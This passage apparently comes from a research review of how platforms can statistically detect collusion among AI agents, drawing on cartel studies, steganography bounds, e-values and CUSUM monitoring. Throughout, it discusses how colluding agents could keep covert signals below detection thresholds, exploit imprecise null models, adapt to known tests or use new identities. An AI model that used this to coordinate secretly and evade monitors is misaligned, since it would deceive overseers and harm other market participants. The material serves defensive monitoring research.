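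Perfect hiding is an exception. If collusive traces have exactly the same distribution as innocent ones, ε is zero however many rounds the defender adds up. This requires the colluders to know the innocent distribution, as *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) explains. Filler and colleagues thought perfect hiding was unlikely with material as complex as digital images. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) is more cautious about the law and points to models in which the hidden message can safely grow in proportion to *n*. Some hidden communication is provably undetectable from text, the worst case that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn of.

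A fixed safe rate can also exist because the defender's null model is imprecise. Suppose innocent agents match anywhere between 50 and 52 per cent of the time, depending on how similar their models are. The defender then has to tolerate a 52 per cent match rate, so colluders who match that often will pass however long the log is. A better null model lowers the safe rate. An imprecise null model seems the more likely reason for Ghanem's conclusion to hold in practice. In the Ethereum auctions described earlier, a test had to ignore even large correlations for this reason.

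### What collusion costs when it has to look like chance

Ghanem estimates that effective collusion may need only one to three bits per round, for example to name the next auction winner. If the colluders need new information in every round, the total they need grows in proportion to the number of rounds, *n*, while the amount they can safely send grows with √*n*. A coalition with a standing arrangement may need no further messages, in which case the defender has to look at results rather than messages.

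The power bound also limits how much collusion can change outcomes such as profit, as long as they appear in the trace. Suppose a coalition's profit from an auction is always between 0 and 1,000 euros. If ε is 0.005 nats for one auction, collusion can raise the expected profit by at most 5 per cent of that range, or 50 euros. To keep the total relative entropy at 0.005 nats over 10,000 independent auctions, the coalition can raise its expected profit by at most 5,000 euros in total, an average of 50 cents per auction.

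So agents gain little from collusion that looks like chance to a defender with the right null model and a complete log. They can gain a great deal if the defender doesn't know what competitive results look like, or can't see the results, as with the test scores of the agents on the German wiki. A coalition that acts only once also leaves little evidence to combine.

A Swiss cartel raised prices while many pairs of its firms passed standard tests for collusion. *Swimming in Dark Water* studies the road builders of the canton of Ticino, who rigged nearly every contract from January 1999 to March 2005. They met weekly and allocated each contract largely by workload and distance from the site, so the winner was often the firm that would have won anyway. Of 103 pairs of firms, only 17 failed Bajari and Ye's test of conditional independence, 34 failed their test of exchangeability, and 43 passed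 both. After the cartel had collapsed, 14 of 26 pairs still failed the exchangeability test, so failing it is weak evidence of collusion, though this sample is small.

The paper describes the cartel as deliberately mimicking competition. The cartel probably wasn't adapting to these tests, because the firms adopted their written agreement in December 1998 and Bajari and Ye published in 2003. A cartel that assigns work efficiently can pass a test based on costs without trying to.

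The cartel's prices, however, were at least 45 per cent above the competitive level, according to a comparison with 40 contracts from the year after it collapsed. The canton's engineers had missed this, probably because they based their cost estimates on earlier bids, which the cartel had also inflated. After the collapse, the lowest bids fell to about 30 per cent below the engineers' estimates. A defender who compares agents' prices with last year's prices on the same platform could make the same mistake, so the paper recommends using independent cost estimates or prices from other regions.

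### Tests that colluders can see coming

Colluders who adapt to a test may lose money by passing it. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) models firms that bid repeatedly and know that a regulator will test their bids. In one example, two firms with equal costs collude most profitably by both bidding the highest price the buyer will accept. A test for nearly tied bids would flag them. To pass, the winner has to bid less some of the time, and if the firms' patience falls within a certain range, this lowers profits enough to make collusion collapse.

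A badly chosen test can make collusion easier. Suppose the regulator investigates every firm whenever the winning price jumps. If one firm undercuts the others, the price war that follows triggers the test and every firm pays a fine. The threat of the fine stops firms from undercutting, so firms that were too impatient to collude before can now do so.

Ortner and colleagues avoid this with safe tests. A firm that bids competitively passes a safe test with a probability that approaches 1 as data accumulate, whatever its rivals do. It can therefore leave the cartel without risking a fine, and the cartel can't use the test as a threat. A regulator can combine two safe tests by flagging firms that fail either one, and the combined test is still safe. Combining a safe test with an unsafe one also gives a safe test if the regulator flags only firms that fail both.

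In this model, the surviving cartels are those that have learned to pass the test, so a test that rarely raises an alarm may be working well or missing every cartel. Adaptation can also leave a detectable pattern in the bids. In about 400 auctions in the Japanese city of Tsuchiura, bids very close to the winning bid were rare, as they would be if a cartel were avoiding tests for close bids. The test of Chassang and colleagues, described earlier, detects this gap. Ortner and colleagues call their evidence of adaptation suggestive, and note that a mediator coordinating the bids could also have produced the gap.

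### Testing continuously

A defender has to keep testing to use accumulating evidence, and each test is another chance for a false alarm. Testing an innocent pair on new data every week at a 1 per cent false-positive rate gives a 41 per cent chance of at least one alarm within a year. Retesting the whole log whenever it grows also raises the chance of a false alarm. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues describe in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022) how scientists who keep collecting data until a result is significant can reach almost any conclusion.

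Their alternative uses e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares an e-value to the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. In the matching example, the bettor starts with one euro. Each match multiplies the money by 0.55/0.5, or 1.1, and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. If the agents are innocent, the expected amount stays at one euro, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 euros is at most 1 per cent. The defender can therefore check after every round and flag the pair if the money reaches 100 euros. *E-Statistics, Group Invariance and Anytime Valid Testing* (2022) proves that flagging at a threshold of 1/α keeps the false-positive rate at or below α, no matter when the defender stops testing.

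If the pair is colluding, the logarithm of the money grows by an average of 0.005 per round, which is again the relative entropy, now measured from the collusive distribution. Reaching 100 euros takes about 920 rounds on average. But the bet loses money against colluders who match less than 52.5 per cent of the time. A defender who doesn't know what to expect can split the euro among several bets. With ten equal bets, the best one has to grow a thousandfold instead of a hundredfold, which takes at most about 50 per cent more rounds.

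Agents may also behave innocently for a long time before they start colluding. After 1,000 innocent rounds, the bettor typically has less than one cent left and would need about 1,900 rounds of collusion to reach 100 euros. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure solves this by topping the bettor's money up to one euro before any round in which it has fallen below that. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) explain in *E-detectors* that if the defender knows the distributions before and after the change, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any method with the same rate of false alarms.

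Because of the top-ups, CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm on any innocent pair. The defender controls how soon this happens on average by setting the threshold, and a threshold of 100 guarantees an average of at least 100 rounds. For a thousand agents, which form 499,500 pairs, a threshold of about 500 million keeps false alarms to at most one per 1,000 rounds across the population. Detecting a pair that matches 55 per cent of the time then takes up to about 4,000 rounds on average. Detecting one that matches 80 per cent of the time takes only about 100, if the defender bets on that rate.

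Shin and colleagues show how to run such procedures without knowing either distribution exactly. Their limit on false alarms holds even if an adversary watches the data and chooses when to begin colluding. Their results on detection delay assume that later data don't depend on earlier data, so colluders who react to the monitoring could slow detection.

Errors in the null model also add up under continuous testing. If innocent copies of one model match 51 per cent of the time but the null model's rate is 50 per cent, a bet on 51 per cent will reach 100 euros after about 23,000 rounds. The defender should allow for a range of innocent behaviour and use only bets that aren't expected to make money anywhere in that range. This protects innocent agents, but it also gives colluders the fixed safe rate described above.

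### Several kinds of trace

Ghanem's proposed detector combines five signals: the dependence between agents' outputs and the outcome, a permutation test on the agents' identities, unusual wording, timing, and patterns of tool calls. Colluders who hide one signal may still show another. If three independent signals each provide 0.005 nats of evidence per round, the number of rounds needed for detection in the example falls from 920 to about 310.

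Multiplying the e-values from different traces is valid only if each bet is fair given the results of the others. This condition may fail if, for example, wording and timing both depend on the task. Averaging the e-values is always valid but yields less evidence. The Ticino study also recommends combining methods. According to the study, simple statistics on the spread of bids would probably have revealed that cartel, but it does not test this.

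### Secret and random tests

Keeping a test secret stops colluders from tailoring their behaviour to it. Secrecy cannot raise the power bound, which already applies to the best possible test. It therefore helps only when the traces of colluding and honest agents differ clearly and the colluders don't know which differences the defender measures. They may work out which ones from who gets flagged. A secret test is also hard for a wrongly accused operator to challenge.

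Random checks work even if the colluders know about them. If a defender investigates a random 10 per cent of auctions and always recognises collusion in those, a coalition that rigs 22 auctions has about a 10 per cent chance of escaping detection. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a similar approach, which Los Angeles airport has used, in which a defender commits to a random schedule and the attacker responds to it. Ortner and colleagues' main results also hold when the date of the test is random. A platform could reasonably compromise by publishing its rules and the general kind of test while keeping the dates and calibration cases private.

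### Stable identities

The defender can combine evidence across sessions only if it can recognise the same agents each time. Suppose a colluding pair meets in 26 sessions of 50 rounds each. Testing all 1,300 rounds together catches the pair 90 per cent of the time. If the agents have new names in every session, the defender has to test each session separately. To keep the overall false-positive rate below 1 per cent, it can flag only pairs that match at least 38 times in a session. The colluders have a less than 5 per cent chance of reaching that threshold in at least one of the 26 sessions.

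Ghanem therefore recommends linking sessions through stable agent identifiers, each of which a platform could tie to a verified operator. An operator could still register through other companies, and honest users would have to give up some privacy. Where identities are unreliable, the defender can pool evidence by operator, model or task, as with short-lived agents.

### Limiting the channels

A defender can also reduce what agents can pass to each other, whether or not any test would detect it. Ghanem suggests accepting only structured inputs to tools, limiting how often agents can act, and disrupting their timing. By the paper's own definition, giving agents more tools should raise the covert rate at which detection becomes possible, not lower it as Ghanem says, because colluders with more channels can send the same amount with a smaller departure from normal behavior in each. Restricting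 tools should therefore make collusion easier to detect.

These limits rarely reduce the capacity to zero. A bid that can take ten values could carry up to 3.3 bits, which is more than Ghanem thinks collusion needs, and an auction can't work without bids. Pricing agents that learn to keep prices high without messages don't need such a channel, but they do need to see what their rivals charge. The Ticino firms could see every bid after each auction, and the study recommends that buyers avoid excessive transparency among bidders. On a platform for agents, this could mean telling each bidder only whether it won, while the defender keeps the full record. Honest bidders would then also learn less about the market and could no longer check the results themselves.
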